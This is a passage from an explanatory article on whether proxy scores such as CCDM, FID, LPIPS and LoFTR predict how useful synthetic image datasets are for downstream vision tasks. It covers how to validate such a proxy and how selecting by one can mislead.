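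The reference set doesn't need real labels. When existing detectors supplied them instead, the best COCO correlation fell only from 0.976 to 0.936 with one detector and 0.965 with another. CCDM took 12.7 minutes per candidate, about a sixth of the training time. It also worked reasonably well with 2,500 images per candidate instead of 10,000, so a developer could test a generator's settings before making the full dataset.

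### The search for a universal proxy

*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (May 2026) compared 12 existing measures on 21 synthetic datasets with published task results. The datasets covered metal parts, driving, aerial photographs, household objects, farming and two collections of bowel polyp images. The tasks were object detection, segmentation and estimating an object's position and orientation.

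Eight measures, including FID, CLIP similarity and LPIPS, compared appearance. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. The other four measures compared structure. Three of these, including MASt3R and LoFTR, count the points that match between two images, as if the images were two views of the same scene.

Across all the datasets, LPIPS had the highest correlation with task results among the appearance measures, at 0.585, and LoFTR had the highest among the structural ones, at 0.545. Both figures depended heavily on DIMO, the collection of metal parts, which supplied only four of the 21 datasets. Without DIMO, LPIPS fell to 0.271, LoFTR fell to 0.160, and MASt3R fell from 0.531 to −0.022, which is practically zero.

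Appearance measures tended to work better where the synthetic and real images differed in lighting, texture or weather, while structural measures did better where viewpoint or object position varied. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmarks differed in many ways.

The overall correlations also combine accuracy scores from different tasks, which have no common scale. A measure could do well just by separating easy benchmarks from hard ones, a weakness the CLER test shares. When the team removed the average difference between benchmarks, the correlation for LPIPS fell to 0.351.

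They then combined DINOv3 features, which describe appearance, with MASt3R in a formula with three fitted coefficients. The formula reached a correlation of 0.834 on the datasets used to fit it. To test it on unfamiliar data, they fitted it on some groups of datasets and applied it to the rest. The median correlation was 0.529 after fitting on two groups and 0.841 after fitting on five, but 19% of the 112 possible splits gave a negative correlation. They conclude that no measure should serve as a universal proxy and that a final test on the task is still necessary.

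### Validating a proxy on one's own task

A proxy may still work for one task and one kind of generator, and a few training runs can show whether it does.

1. Choose the proxy first, including its network, its settings and the reference set.
2. Pick five or more candidates that differ in the same ways as the datasets to be ranked later. If the choice will be between guidance values, vary the guidance.
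3. Train the downstream model on each candidate, following the full protocol, but measure it on the validation data instead of the final test set.
4. Compare the rankings, for instance with Kendall's τ, and check how much accuracy the proxy's first choice loses against the best candidate.
5. Do the same for the FID and for a simple rule such as "choose the lowest guidance". If the proxy does no better, it isn't worth the trouble.

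Three candidates are too few to test a proxy, because a useless score would rank them correctly one time in six. With four the chance is one in 24, and with five it is one in 120. Trying many proxies makes a chance match more likely. If a developer tried 32 useless, independent scores on four candidates, at least one would rank them correctly about 74% of the time. Versions of the same score give similar rankings, so the real risk is lower, but a proxy picked this way needs checking on new candidates.

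Fitting a formula takes more runs than checking a fixed score. When the audit's three-coefficient formula was fitted to three datasets, the typical correlation was 1.000 on those three and 0.611 on the remaining datasets. With ten datasets, it reached 0.755 on the remaining ones. With five datasets, the formula beat LPIPS and LoFTR, which need no fitting, in only 55% of random draws.

At Nam and colleagues' speeds, scoring 20 candidates and then training once on each of five would take about 11 hours, compared with 26 hours for training on all 20. For 100 candidates, scoring them all and training on five would take about 28 hours, compared with 130 for training on all 100. With only five or six candidates, it is simpler to train on all of them.

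The check needs repeating when the generator family changes, because the relationship between a score and task results can change too, as it did for FID in the glaucoma study. It also needs repeating for a new task, downstream model or reference set, or when generated data is used to add to real data instead of replacing it. Two or three new training runs may be enough to show that an old ranking no longer holds, but not to prove that it still does.

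### Why selecting by a proxy can break it

A proxy that ranks a broad range of datasets correctly may do worse among the best ones, where the differences are smaller. In Nam and colleagues' COCO test, the six sets generated with a guidance of 1 were the best generated sets. Among them, the published figures give a Spearman correlation of about 0.64 between CCDM's ranking and detection accuracy, compared with 0.98 overall. The generated set with the best CCDM score was still good, with a detection accuracy of 0.194 against 0.199 for the best set.

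Every proxy overrates some datasets, and choosing the dataset with the highest score favours them. The more candidates a developer scores, the more likely it is that the winner is overrated, in which case it will usually perform worse on the task than its score predicted.

Repeatedly selecting generators by a metric can change the data they produce. If a developer keeps adjusting a generator to raise CLER, the images may cluster around the centre of each class, because variety doesn't raise the score. Selecting for CCDM might lead the developer to drop difficult scenes. Tuning a generator directly on a Fréchet distance is a stronger form of the same process.

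Proxies that reward similarity can also reward copying. The quality score in SDV, a software package for synthetic tables, excludes patterns involving three or more columns, partly because a very close match can mean the data is just a copy of the original.

A safer way to use a proxy is to discard the worst candidates and train on each of the best three or four. Training on one more candidate, chosen at random from the rest, gives a running check on the proxy. If that candidate does as well as the shortlisted ones, the proxy is no longer helping.
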